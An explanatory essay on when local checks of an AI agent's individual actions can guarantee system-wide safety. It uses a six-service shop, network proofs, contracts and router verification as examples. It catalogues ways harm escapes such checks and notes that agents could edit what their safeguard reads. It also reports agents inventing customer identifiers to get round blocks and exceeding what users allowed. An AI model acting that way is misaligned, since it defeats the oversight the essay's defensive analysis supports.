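# When Checking Only the Neighbourhood of an AI Agent's Action Is Enough, and Which Wider Harms Escape

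## What is a local check of an AI agent's action, and why not check everything?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a command line or a cloud console. An action is one change the agent makes to a system, such as a tool call, code edit, restart or configuration change. Some actions do damage, so people who deploy agents usually add a safeguard that checks each action before it is carried out. Because the safeguard can rarely examine everything the action might affect, it examines the action and what is close to it, and allows the action if nothing there looks wrong.

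Agents already act on live systems under safeguards of this kind. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent at Google that investigates alerts and repairs minor incidents by itself, while a human approves critical repairs. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) expects some other teams to follow. He worries about incidents in which an agent tries a repair and makes matters worse before humans get involved.

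### A shop with six services

For example, an online shop might run as six services, which are separate programs that call one another over a network. Customers browse the storefront, which relies on checkout. Checkout relies on payment to charge the card. The orders service also relies on payment, because it records a purchase only once the money has arrived. The warehouse relies on orders for its packing list, and delivery relies on the warehouse's list to book vans. Payment has become slow, and an operations agent proposes to restart it.

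A dependency graph is a map of such a system, with a point for each component and a link wherever one component relies on another. The neighbourhood of radius d around a component contains every component within d links of it. Around payment, radius 1 includes checkout and orders, radius 2 adds the storefront and the warehouse, and radius 3 adds delivery. A local check uses only the action and its neighbourhood to decide whether the action may go ahead. With d = 2, the shop's check examines five of the six services.

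The shop's owner cares about system-wide properties, requirements on the whole system such as "every customer can still pay" or "every paid order leaves in a van". Whether an action endangers them depends on its affected set: the components whose working state the action changes, wherever they are. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, call this the "blast set" and define it by comparing the system before and after. If x(v) is the state of component v before the action and x′(v) its state afterwards, the affected set is

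B = { v : x′(v) ≠ x(v) }.

The formula doesn't include a radius or require harm. If the restart fixes payment, payment is in the affected set even though everyone is better off.

An escape is a harm from one action, or from several combined, that occurs even though every local check passed. Suppose the restart begins just before noon and takes four minutes. Checkout prompts customers to try again, the storefront stays up, the orders service catches up, and the warehouse's list comes out four minutes late, which the check tolerates. But the delivery service books its vans at noon from the warehouse's list, which is still empty, so it books none. The day's parcels don't go out, even though all five services that the check examined are in order.

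### What safeguards inspect in 2026

Many safeguards work with a radius close to zero. Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model, the classifier, that judges each risky tool call by the company's coding agent before it runs. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the output of earlier tools or anything else, so neither the agent's arguments nor text planted by an attacker can influence the classifier's decision. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because a developer can review and undo them. *StepGuard* (2026) describes another group's guard model, which receives similar input: the user's request, the available tools, the history so far and the proposed action. Neither design includes a map of the wider system.

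Anthropic has since given the classifier slightly more context, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This includes whether a code push will go to a public or private destination, and whether a destructive command would discard uncommitted work. The company made the check the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

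The usual check for a code change is a test suite, which covers one repository, the store that holds a single project's code. Su and colleagues point out that an agent typically works inside one repository and runs that repository's tests, so a change can pass all of them and still break another team's service.

Operations agents come nearest to the check in the shop. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system called GuardedAct that simulates each proposed repair on a stripped-down copy of the services before allowing it. The simulation follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds, and the risk score counts services up to three links away. The score of an action a is

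B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a),

summed over every service s in the neighbourhood. Here w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated time that the service spends degraded, meaning that its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

GuardedAct then combines the score, B, with r, a rating of how easy that type of action is to undo, into a "rollback confidence" of 1 − (B/Bmax)(1 − r). An action runs automatically if the result is at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a human. Restarts have r = 0.10, so a restart with half the maximum score gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and goes to a human. Undoing a configuration change (r = 0.90) with the same score gets 0.95 and runs. Bmax is the highest score among the repairs proposed for the same incident, so a dangerous repair can get a high confidence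 if another proposed repair is more dangerous. The method also assumes a complete dependency graph, which Cai and colleagues concede fast-changing systems may not have.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a Google gateway that performs a dry run of each proposed repair, verifies spare capacity and checks for other actions already under way. Its risk assessment also uses facts that don't belong to any neighbourhood, namely the time of day, current software rollouts and open incidents. The time of day matters because taking a group of servers out of service may be harmless on a quiet morning but dangerous when regional demand peaks.

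### Why checking the whole system costs so much

The alternative is to examine every situation the whole system could get into. Programs called model checkers do this for a simplified model of a system by visiting each state the model can reach and testing the property there. But there can be too many states to visit. If component i can be in sᵢ states, a system of n components can be in at most s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ states. If each of the shop's services has ten states (idle, busy, restarting and so on), there are up to a million joint states, and each further service multiplies that number by ten.

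*A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026), which covers a long-lived family of verification tools, puts the current limit for generating states one by one at around 10¹⁰ states. Ten services with ten states each could reach it. GuardedAct's test application ran on 30 small units of software. With ten states each, those could have up to 10³⁰ combined states. Even a small system can suddenly become too large to check. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) reports a complete check of two computers, each running one scan and sharing two servers, at about 22 million states. With two scans each, the checker ran out of memory.

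*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) stresses that the product is only an upper bound, because many combinations may never occur. A short invariant, a statement that holds at the start and after every permitted step, can establish a property for infinitely many states without examining each one. Some whole-system checks are also fast in practice. *TraceFix* (2026) applied a model checker to the rules by which teams of agents coordinate their work. The models ranged from 30 states for three agents to 7.7 million for seven, and every check finished within a minute. The models covered agents, locks, counters and message channels, but not the software on which the agents act.

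Su and colleagues observe that executing every component a change might affect would show exactly which ones it does affect, but doing this after every agent action is impractical. On a live system, the test would also require taking the action that is being checked.

An agent also takes many actions, and often works beside other agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe plans, based on a systematic search that ended in May 2026. The verified systems it covers handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Large software tasks can take more than 100, and autonomous research more than 500. The number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In the shop example, five kinds of repair and six services give the agent 30 choices at each step, so there are about 24 million possible plans of five steps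 and about 2 × 10⁴⁴ of thirty.

Adding agents changes the type of problem as well as its size. For one agent, the time needed to check a property in the most common branching-time logic grows as a polynomial in the size of the model. When several agents run at once, the same problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models, and no polynomial-time method is known for such problems. Checking what a group of agents could jointly bring about can be harder still. If the agents remember everything they have observed but cannot see one another's internal state, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case. Dantas and colleagues regard that as the realistic situation for agents built on language models. The two multi-agent studies in their review avoided this problem by treating the whole team as a single machine. These are all worst-case results, and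 the coordination rules in *TraceFix* show that particular cases can be easy.

The methods in the review that need little computation all involve trade-offs. A monitor that tests each action against fixed rules needs only milliseconds per rule, but it cannot assess actions the agent has not yet generated. One tool for analysing agent workflows handled graphs of 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only for workflows fixed in advance, and most agents plan as they go. Checking agents one at a time misses problems that arise between them, including collusion and cascades, in which one failure causes others. In the one study that measured the trade-off, a safeguard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, largely because they invented customer identifiers to get round the blocks. That result comes from two open-weight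 models on a single benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest grade of certainty.

### Missed harm and needless blocks

A local check can fail by letting a harmful action through, which is a false negative, or by blocking a harmless one, which is a false positive. With the same information, a stricter rule usually produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. The two stages of Anthropic's check show this tradeoff. The fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reviewed only the actions the first had flagged, reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, all from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user allowed.

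The same tradeoff appears in GuardedAct. When Cai and colleagues raise the required confidence from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate falls from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions sent to a human rises from 5% to 80% and fewer incidents end in recovery.

A check of a wider neighbourhood can catch harm that a narrower check misses, but the main drawbacks are more computation and delay. If three further services rely on each service, a neighbourhood of radius 2 holds 13 components, radius 3 holds 40 and radius 4 holds 121. GuardedAct's simulation already adds about eight seconds to each repair. GuardedAct stops at three links because, in a pilot study, effects farther out made up less than 2% of the total degradation.

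A wider check can also block more harmless actions if its rule is crude. The dependency graph shows that a change can reach a component, but not whether the component will break. Methods that cover the whole system by discarding detail have a similar problem. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes them as sound, meaning that they overlook no violation, but prone to false alarms. Some misses are also unrelated to how far the harm is from the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

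### Five ways for harm to escape

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that approval gates still allow unexpected interactions between tools, cascading failures and actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". In the shop, the two-link check can miss harm in five ways, and increasing the radius reliably fixes only the first.

1. The harm spreads past the radius, as when delivery, three links from payment, books no vans.
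2. It travels by a link that the map lacks, a hidden dependency: delivery reads its van prices from a file that payment rewrites at every start, and nobody ever recorded the connection.
3. It needs several actions: one agent restarts the first copy of payment while another restarts the second, and either restart alone would have done no harm.
4. It shows only when someone compares runs, a run being one complete sequence of an agent's actions: the agent puts off restarts whenever a certain large customer is buying, so their timing gives away a confidential order although no single run breaks a rule.
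5. It appears after the check has stopped looking: the simulation ends after sixty seconds, and the restarted service slowly fills its memory and fails that night.

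## When does a check of one part prove something about the whole?

For some system-wide properties, no check with a fixed radius can give the right answer every time. Suppose an agent proposes to remove one link from a computer network that must stay connected, meaning that every computer can reach every other. If the computers form a ring, removing any one link is harmless because traffic can go round the other way, but if they form a chain, removing any link splits the network in two.

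With d = 2, the check examines six computers in a row: the two that the link joins and two more on each side. This neighbourhood looks the same on a ring of eight or more computers as it does in the middle of a chain of eight or more, so the check must give the same answer in both cases. Approving the link's removal would break the chain, and blocking it would prevent a harmless change to the ring. A larger radius only raises the number of computers at which this problem starts, from eight with d = 2 to 204 with d = 100.

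Even if every computer has a unique name, checking the neighbourhood of a link can't show whether removing it will split the network. If a link on the far side of a ring is cut, the ring becomes a chain, but the neighbourhood of the agent's link stays exactly the same. In practice, a distant link could easily fail unnoticed, and an agent could then split the network by removing a link that the map still shows as spare.

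Running a check at every computer doesn't help either. Feuilloley (2019), in *Introduction to local certification*, considers networks in which each computer examines itself and its neighbours, then either accepts or raises an alarm. The network passes only if every computer accepts. No rule of this kind can accept every chain and reject every ring. To reject a ring, at least one computer must raise an alarm, but the same computer with the same two neighbours also occurs in the middle of some chain, where the alarm would be false. For a similar reason, no such rule can detect the removal of the agent's link from a chain without also raising false alarms. The removal leaves two shorter chains, and each computer in them has surroundings that also occur in some unbroken chain.

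Some properties are much easier to check because they only concern neighbours. Suppose every server has to use a different power supply from its backup. If each server passes a comparison with its own backup, the property holds for the whole data centre, and an agent that moves one server only has to repeat the comparisons involving that server. Feuilloley's example is graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours.

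### Storing a proof in the network

Whether a network is connected depends on the whole network, but extra information stored at each computer can make it checkable from neighbours alone. *Proof labeling schemes*, by Korman, Kutten and Peleg, defines a pair of algorithms for this. One assigns a label to every computer, and the other uses the labels to verify a property of the whole network.

For connectedness, the labels describe a spanning tree, a set of links that joins all the nodes without forming a loop. One node is the root. Every node stores the root's name, its distance from the root along the tree, and its parent, the next node on the way to the root. When an agent proposes to remove a link, the check reads the labels at the link's two ends. If neither end has the other as its parent, the link lies outside the tree. Removing it is then safe, because every node keeps its route to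 the root and can still reach every other node through it.

This works only if the labels are correct, which the nodes can also verify locally. Each node checks that its neighbours store the same root name and that its parent's distance is one less than its own. Only the node with the root's name may have distance 0. Following the parents from any node reduces the distance by one at each step, so the route can't loop and has to end at the root. If the labels don't describe a spanning tree, at least one node finds an inconsistency, whoever wrote them. Feuilloley contrasts such labels with "advice", which the nodes have to trust. The difference matters if an agent can edit the records that its own safeguard reads.

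The labels are small. In a network of a million nodes, a name or a distance takes about 20 bits, so each node's label takes about 60 bits. Göös and Suomela (2011), in *Locally Checkable Proofs*, extend the idea to checks of any fixed radius. They list spanning trees among the problems whose labels must grow in size with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

The tree also keeps the network connected when removals are combined. If a network has 1,000 nodes and 5,000 links, the tree uses 999 links. Several agents could remove the other 4,001 in any order, or all at once, without disconnecting anything. This works because every approved action preserves the same invariant, that the tree is intact.

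The main drawback is that the check blocks harmless removals. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, the tree contains all but one of the links, so the check blocks 999 of the 1,000 possible removals, even though any one of them would be harmless. Allowing one of those takes more work than the check itself, because the system has to find a replacement link and rewrite the labels, which can change the distances stored at hundreds of nodes.

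Labels also can't show that a network is connected if it might already be in pieces. Each piece could have its own tree and root, and every node's check would still succeed. Göös and Suomela therefore list connectedness in general networks as having no proof of any size. The argument about removing links avoids this problem because it starts from a connected network. An operator could also avoid it by building one particular root's name into every node's check, because a piece without that root can't have consistent labels. The theory excludes this solution because it covers only properties that don't depend on names, but a company running its own network could use it.

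The amount of storage roughly measures how local a property is. These are some of the results, up to constant factors, reported by Feuilloley and by Göös and Suomela.

| Property of a connected network with n nodes | Storage per node |
|---|---|
| Linked nodes have different colours, given the colours | none |
| One given node can reach another, with two-way links | 1 bit |
| One given node can't reach another | 1 bit |
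| A given set of links is a spanning tree | log n bits |
| No two nodes are more than k links apart | between n/k and n log n bits |
| Any property that a computer can decide | at most n² bits |

The single bit for unreachability could help keep the public internet from reaching a customer database. An operator marks every machine that the internet can reach and leaves the database unmarked. An agent may then add any connection except one from a marked machine to an unmarked one. The last row is less encouraging because, with n² bits, each node can store a map of the entire network and check the property on it, which amounts to a whole-system check at every node.

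### Contracts between components

Labels like these describe a system's structure at one moment, but many requirements concern what components do over time. The equivalent for those requirements is a contract, which sets out what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, introduced contracts for programs that share memory. In one example, several tasks search different parts of a list for the first entry that passes some test. They share a number t, the lowest matching position so far. A task can stop early once it has gone past t, but only if no other task will later raise t. So each task assumes that the others never raise t, and guarantees that it will itself change t only by lowering it to a position that passes the test. Jones calls these the rely-condition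 and the guarantee-condition. The tasks can run together if each one's guarantee implies what the others rely on:

guaranteeᵢ ⇒ relyⱼ, for every two different tasks i and j.

Two years earlier, Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, had used pairs of statements in a similar way for programs that communicate only by messages. Pnueli (1984), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, brought the approach to temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". In this style, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that component M guarantees G whenever A holds. The basic assume-guarantee rule is:

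If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together, and "true" means nothing is assumed. In words, if M₁ guarantees G whenever A holds, and M₂ guarantees A, then the two together guarantee G.

*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) sets out the short proof for any number of components. M₂ can do everything the combined system does, so A holds. M₁ can do it all too, and since A holds, so does G. The proof requires the models of M₁ and M₂ to include every way the components affect each other. If both components run on one machine and its memory fills up, the combined system may do something that neither model allows.

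A safeguard can therefore check a change to one component without examining the others. When an agent edits M₁, the safeguard only has to verify that the new version still satisfies ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩, because the rest of the proof remains valid. If a two-state contract can describe the surroundings of each of the shop's six ten-state services, checking one service visits at most 20 states and checking all six visits at most 120, compared with up to a million for the whole shop.

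A suitable A can be hard to find. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that the rule is complete, meaning that whenever the combined system has the property, some choice of A proves it. But the A in their proof describes everything the other component can do, so checking against it is no less work than checking the whole system. Contracts save work only when a component depends on a few simple facts about its surroundings. Leslie Lamport, who helped develop the theory, became sceptical of its practical value. His *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* discusses when splitting a proof is "worth the bother".

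### When two contracts depend on each other

Components often rely on each other. Suppose M₁ guarantees G₁ if G₂ holds, and M₂ guarantees G₂ if G₁ holds. *A Logical View of Composition* calls the inference that both guarantees hold "obviously (and intriguingly) circular". Whether the inference is correct depends on the kind of guarantee.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two tiny programs. The numbers c and d both start at 0. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. In the first case, each program's contract is to keep its own number at 0 as long as the other number stays at 0. Both programs satisfy this contract, and both numbers stay at 0. In the second case, each program's contract is to make its own number eventually become 1 if the other number does. Both programs satisfy this contract too, because each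 would copy a 1 if one appeared. But neither program produces a 1, so neither number ever becomes 1.

The "always" version works because of induction over time. For it to work, each contract has to take this form:

If the other component's guarantee has held up to step n, this component's guarantee holds up to step n + 1.

Both guarantees hold at the start. If both hold up to step n, each component's assumption has also held up to then, so its contract requires its guarantee to hold at step n + 1. Both guarantees therefore hold at every step, as long as neither component breaks its contract.

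The extra step is essential. Abadi and Lamport had earlier written contracts as plain implications, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". A component could break its guarantee first and still satisfy such a contract if its surroundings later broke the assumption. The version with the extra step doesn't allow this.

A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and any violation of it occurs at a particular moment. A requirement that something good eventually happens has no such moment of failure. Abadi and Lamport call failures of this second kind "sins of omission", and the induction can't exclude them because it works by ruling out a first failure.

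This could easily happen in the shop. Suppose the payment service doesn't start until the orders service reports that it is ready, and orders doesn't start until payment does. Each service satisfies a contract to start eventually if the other one does. When an agent tries to restart them after an outage, both local checks pass, but neither service ever starts. Jones acknowledged in 1983 that the method couldn't yet handle this kind of mutual waiting, called deadlock.

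One solution is to set a deadline. "Payment is ready within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because any violation is known once 60 seconds have passed. With the extra step in the contract, payment has to be ready on time even if orders misses the same deadline. A version of payment that only waits for orders can't satisfy this, so a local check of payment finds the fault. A designer could also remove the circle by having one service start without waiting.

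Namjoshi and Trefler found that several circular rules in practical use were sound but incomplete, meaning that some true properties, mostly about something eventually happening, could not be proved with them. They also showed how to turn circular proofs into non-circular ones and back. So engineers may use circular contracts because they suit components that exchange messages in both directions, but the circularity doesn't make more properties provable.

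### The frame rule and shared resources

Contracts explain how to check a component that others depend on. The frame rule deals with the parts of a system that an action doesn't touch. It belongs to separation logic, a method for proving programs correct that grew out of O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang (2001), *Local Reasoning about Programs that Alter Data Structures*. The rule is:

{P} C {Q} implies {P * R} C {Q * R}.

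The left side means that if P is true before command C runs, then C runs without error and Q is true when it finishes. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, calls the star the "separating conjunction". P * R means that memory splits into two non-overlapping parts, one satisfying P and the other R. So if a proof about C needs only the part of memory that P describes, anything true of the rest stays true after C runs.

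For example, let C be a command that changes payment's timeout from 30 to 60 seconds. Let P be the condition that the stored timeout is 30, Q the condition that it is 60, and R the condition that the warehouse's list contains 400 parcels. We can conclude by the frame rule that the list still contains 400 parcels after the change, without examining the warehouse. R could also describe a thousand other services. In terms of the affected set, the rule proves that every component whose state changes while C runs lies within the memory that P describes.

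The rule's side condition is that C must not modify any variable that R mentions. This is needed because the star separates only areas of memory, and named variables lie outside those areas. Suppose R says "the memory cell at address x contains 5", and C makes x point to another cell. The original cell still contains 5, but R now refers to a different cell and may be false.

P also has to account for every memory cell that C uses. If C reads a cell that P leaves out, {P} C {Q} is false in separation logic, so the frame rule doesn't apply. This makes the rule much stronger than an ordinary test of C, which could pass even if C also overwrote something elsewhere.

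The frame rule can't cover a resource that is missing from the model, such as bandwidth, a usage quota or processor time. Suppose an agent starts a backup that writes only to its own disk. Its memory doesn't overlap with checkout's, so the frame rule proves that the backup leaves checkout's data alone. But both use a network connection that carries 1,000 megabits a second. The backup takes 800 and checkout needs 400, so checkout slows down and customers can't pay, even though the proof about the data is correct.

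A designer can often fix this by adding the resource to the model. P then includes 800 units of bandwidth and R includes 400. Since only 1,000 units exist, memory and bandwidth can't be split into parts that satisfy P and R, so P * R is false and the rule doesn't apply. The safeguard should then block the backup or give it a lower limit. But someone has to think of bandwidth in advance, along with every other resource that two components might use up together.

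### A retry setting that overloads payment

The same problem appears in contracts, as a small change to the shop can show. Payment promises an answer within 200 milliseconds if it receives at most 100 requests a second. It has two clients, checkout and orders, which may each send at most 50. If r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which they send requests, the proof is:

r₁ ≤ 50 and r₂ ≤ 50, so r₁ + r₂ ≤ 100, so payment answers within 200 ms.

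Customers report that some purchases fail, so an agent changes checkout's retry setting to allow up to three attempts at each payment instead of one. Checkout handles up to 50 purchases a second, so it could now send payment 150 requests a second. With another 50 from orders, payment could receive 200 a second, twice as many as its contract allows.

A test on an ordinary day may not reveal how much checkout's retries can add to the load on payment. If a fraction f of attempts fail independently, checkout sends an average of 1 + f + f² requests per purchase. With 30 purchases a second and 2% of attempts failing, checkout sends about 31 requests a second, well below the limit. If payment slows so much that every attempt times out, checkout triples its requests just when payment is least able to handle them.

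Suppose checkout's contract limits it to sending 50 requests a second. The safeguard multiplies 50 purchases a second by three attempts each, gets 150, and can block the change without examining payment or orders. The agent can still allow retries if it caps total requests, including retries, at 50 a second.

Suppose checkout's contract covers only success, for example "at least 99% of purchases succeed when one attempt in ten fails". Going from one attempt to three independent attempts raises the success rate from 90% to 99.9%. The safeguard approves the change because it is an improvement by the contract's standard.

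In this second case, the contracts were inadequate before the agent did anything. Payment assumes at most 100 requests a second, but a contract about success rates doesn't imply that limit. Checking whether the contracts fit together would have revealed the gap on the first day. The method therefore needs two kinds of check. The first is that the contracts fit together, which requires considering every connection between components. The second, done for each action, is that the changed component still satisfies its own contract. Only the second is local, and passing it proves very little if nobody has done the first.

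The wording of the limit also matters. Checkout could guarantee "at most 50 requests a second as long as payment answers within 200 ms". If only slow answers cause retries, checkout meets this guarantee even with three attempts, and the circular argument is valid because both statements are safety properties. But the argument holds only while its assumptions do. If a faulty disk slows payment for a few seconds, the limit no longer applies, and checkout's retries can keep payment slow after the disk recovers. An unconditional limit of 50 still applies during the fault.

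The proof also assumes that payment has only two clients. If an agent connects a fraud-detection service that sends 20 requests a second, checkout and orders still satisfy their contracts, but the total can reach 120. When an action adds a connection to a component, the check must therefore add up the limits of all that component's clients. This still needs only a radius of 1 around payment, provided that the dependency graph includes every client.

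### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, argues that validating the components of a system of AI agents separately gives no formal guarantee for the whole system, however well the components are designed. The proof uses two agents, each with one of the two abilities that a forbidden outcome requires. Each agent passes a separate check because it can't produce the outcome alone, but the two together can.

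The example is correct, but the conclusion is too broad if it includes contracts. Each agent is safe only if no other agent supplies the ability it lacks. If its contract states that assumption, the other agent visibly violates it, so the two contracts are incompatible. Spera distinguishes the result from assume-guarantee reasoning because neither agent breaks a guarantee and because agents can gain abilities after a check. The second point is a real difficulty, since each new ability means checking again whether the contracts are compatible. Even repeating this check is not enough for some security requirements, because they depend on comparisons between runs.

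In ordinary software, the more common problem is that nobody has written the contracts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Model Checking* that code written by language models often depends on a function's callers to take precautions that the function itself does not enforce. They built a tool in which language models propose a contract for each function and a model checker tests it on runs up to a chosen length.

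One example is a function, adapted from an AI-generated project, that reads four bytes from memory without checking that four are available. The tool's initial contract requires only a valid starting address. The model checker then finds a case with fewer than four bytes, in which the function reads past the end. No existing caller can cause this case, so the tool strengthens the contract to require four readable bytes instead of reporting an active bug. When it checks a caller, it must prove that the caller supplies four bytes, and it replaces the function with a stand-in that may return anything the contract allows.

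With the contract in place, a safeguard can check an agent's new call to the function by looking only at that call. Without it, the agent could add a call that passes two bytes, and a check of the unchanged function would find nothing new. But Sun and colleagues' proofs cover only callers inside the project. Outside programs can also call the function, and if one passes too few bytes, the function can still read past the end of the data.

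## Where have local checks proved a system-wide property, and does the method carry over to AI agents?

The best evidence that local checks can work at scale comes from internet routing. Networks send one another announcements, called routes, of the addresses they can reach, mostly through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A router's import rules determine which routes it accepts from each neighbour, and its export rules determine which routes it passes on to each neighbour. Both sets of rules also determine how the router edits those routes.

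A mistake in one router's rules can misdirect traffic far away, and *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) lists such mistakes among the major causes of internet outages. Most verification tools before *LIGHTYEAR* (Tang, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) modelled all the routers together and couldn't handle the largest networks. *LIGHTYEAR* checks each router's rules separately.

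### A proof built from checks of single routers

Their example has three connected routers. R1 links to an internet provider (ISP1), R2 to a second provider (ISP2), and R3 to a customer. The operator doesn't want to carry traffic between the two providers, so no route from ISP1 may go out to ISP2. To enforce this, R1 attaches the tag 100:1 to every route it accepts from ISP1, and R2 never sends ISP2 a route with that tag.

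The operator gives Lightyear the routers' configurations, the end-to-end property and an invariant for every router and link. Three invariants cover the whole network:

- On the link from ISP1 to R1, any route may appear.
- On the link from R2 to ISP2, no route comes from ISP1.
- Everywhere else, every route from ISP1 carries the tag 100:1.

Lightyear then generates up to three checks for each direction of each link. Let I(X) be the set of routes that the invariant at X allows. For the link from A to B, the checks are:

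- Import: if a route is in I(A→B) and B accepts it, the edited route is in I(B).
- Export: if a route is in I(A) and A sends it to B, the edited route is in I(A→B).
- Origination: every route that A itself creates and sends to B is in I(A→B).

A constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, tests each check against every possible route. If a check fails, the solver returns a route that breaks the invariant, and the operator can see which rule caused the failure.

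In the example, R1's import check passes because R1 adds the tag, and R2's export check passes because R2 drops tagged routes. R3's checks pass only if R3 never removes the tag from a route that came from ISP1. An operator who tested only the tagging and the filtering could miss R3 removing the tag, which would let a route travel from ISP1 through R1, R3 and R2 to ISP2.

The whole-network result follows by induction. Every route either came from outside, started at a router or reached its present place from a neighbouring one. If all routes so far have satisfied the invariants, the checks ensure that the next one does too. A final check confirms that the invariant at the place named in the end-to-end property implies that property. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, because the check at each router assumes that its neighbours' invariants hold. The argument doesn't depend on which links are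 working or what outside networks announce, so the property holds under any combination of failures and announcements.

However, a router that rejects every route would pass all of these checks, so an agent could stop traffic between the providers by cutting off the customer. Lightyear therefore has a second kind of proof, which shows that a wanted route arrives. The operator specifies a path, such as customer to R3 to R2 to ISP2, and describes an acceptable route at each point. One group of checks shows that every router on the path passes acceptable routes along. A second group shows that any competing route a router might prefer is also acceptable, since a router uses only its best route to each destination.

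For R2 to forward the customer's routes, R3 has to remove any 100:1 tag they arrive with. Removing the tag doesn't break the first property, because these routes didn't come from ISP1. The second proof depends more on outside conditions, since the customer has to announce the route and every link on the path has to work.

### What an agent's change requires

As with other contracts, when an agent edits R3's rules and the invariants stay the same, only R3's checks need to run again. Tang and colleagues tested networks in which every router connects to every other and to one outside neighbour. With 100 routers, this takes 30,000 checks, 300 for each router. In a network where each router has four neighbours, a change to one router needs 12 checks, however large the network is.

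The theorem also covers several agents acting at once. If two agents edit two routers and both sets of checks pass, every check passes for the combined configuration. In the shop, however, two restarts that were each harmless alone could together take down both copies of payment, because no invariant required one copy to stay up.

The method is stricter when an agent changes how the network keeps its property. Suppose the agent plans to replace the tag 100:1 with 200:1 everywhere. Changing R1 first fails R1's check, even if the agent would update R2 a minute later. The agent could instead have R1 add both tags and R2 drop routes carrying either one. It would then rewrite the invariant to require 200:1, rerun the checks that mention it (nearly all of them in this example), and finally remove the old tag.

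The proofs also leave out link capacity, so an agent's change could pass every check and still overload a link.

### Six months on a cloud network

At publication, Tang and colleagues had used Lightyear for six months on a major cloud provider's network, with hundreds of routers and tens of thousands of links between them. They checked that the network never accepts 11 kinds of bad route from its peers. The slowest property took 15 minutes to verify, with the checks running one after another. They found 11 configuration errors. In one case, a handful of connections among hundreds of similar ones filtered routes differently. None of the errors had yet caused immediate harm, but a failure or a change in the routes announced from outside could have made them harmful.

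The provider also reuses private addresses in dozens of regions, and routes to them must stay inside their own region. Here Lightyear found a router using a tag that was missing from the company's records. The mismatch could have redirected some traffic.

On the synthetic networks, Lightyear verified 100 routers in 5.5 minutes. Minesweeper, a tool that models the whole network at once, didn't finish verifying 40 within two hours.

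The invariants came from reading configurations and talking to the network's operators, usually over several rounds. Some checks failed because the invariants had missed a special case, not because a router was faulty. A wrong invariant can cause false alarms, but it can't produce a false proof, because the theorem applies to any invariants that pass all the checks. A wrong end-to-end property is more dangerous, because Lightyear would correctly prove a property the operator didn't need.

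### Four routers and a preferred route

Lightyear can't prove properties that depend on the length of a path or on which of several routes a router prefers. *CB-VER* (Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can. In its four-router example, traffic from E can reach A through B or C, and the operator wants it to go through B, perhaps because that path is cheaper. E's import rules give routes from B a preference of 300, while all other routes have 100, and E chooses the route with the highest preference.

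E may still use C for a while if C's route arrives first. The operator therefore requires that E eventually settle on the path through B and stay there as long as conditions don't change. The operator supplies two sets for each router v. I(v) includes every route that v might select at any time, and Q(v) includes every route it might settle on. Q(E) contains only two-step routes with preference 300 that avoid C.

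The tool, CB-VER, then tests each link. A link from u to v passes if the following holds for every pair of routes s and t:

If s is in Q(u) and t is in I(v), the better of t and the route v imports from s is in Q(v).

In words, once u has settled and its route reaches v, v must also select a route from its settled set, whatever it was using before. The results for the four routers are:

| Link | Result | Reason |
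|---|---|---|
| A to B | passes | the direct route is shorter than any other that B could have |
| A to C | passes | the same holds for C |
| B to E | passes | preference 300 beats 100 |
| C to E | fails | if C's route arrives first, E selects a path through C |

A settles immediately because it is the destination. The links that pass the check lead from A to B and C, and from B to E, so every router eventually settles, as required. The one link that fails doesn't prevent this, because E can settle through B.

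Suppose an agent tidying E's configuration deletes the line that sets the preference to 300. The link from B to E then fails its check, leaving no passing link into E, so CB-VER rejects the change. If the operator had required only that E can reach A by some path, Q(E) would contain every usable route, and both links into E would pass before and after the edit.

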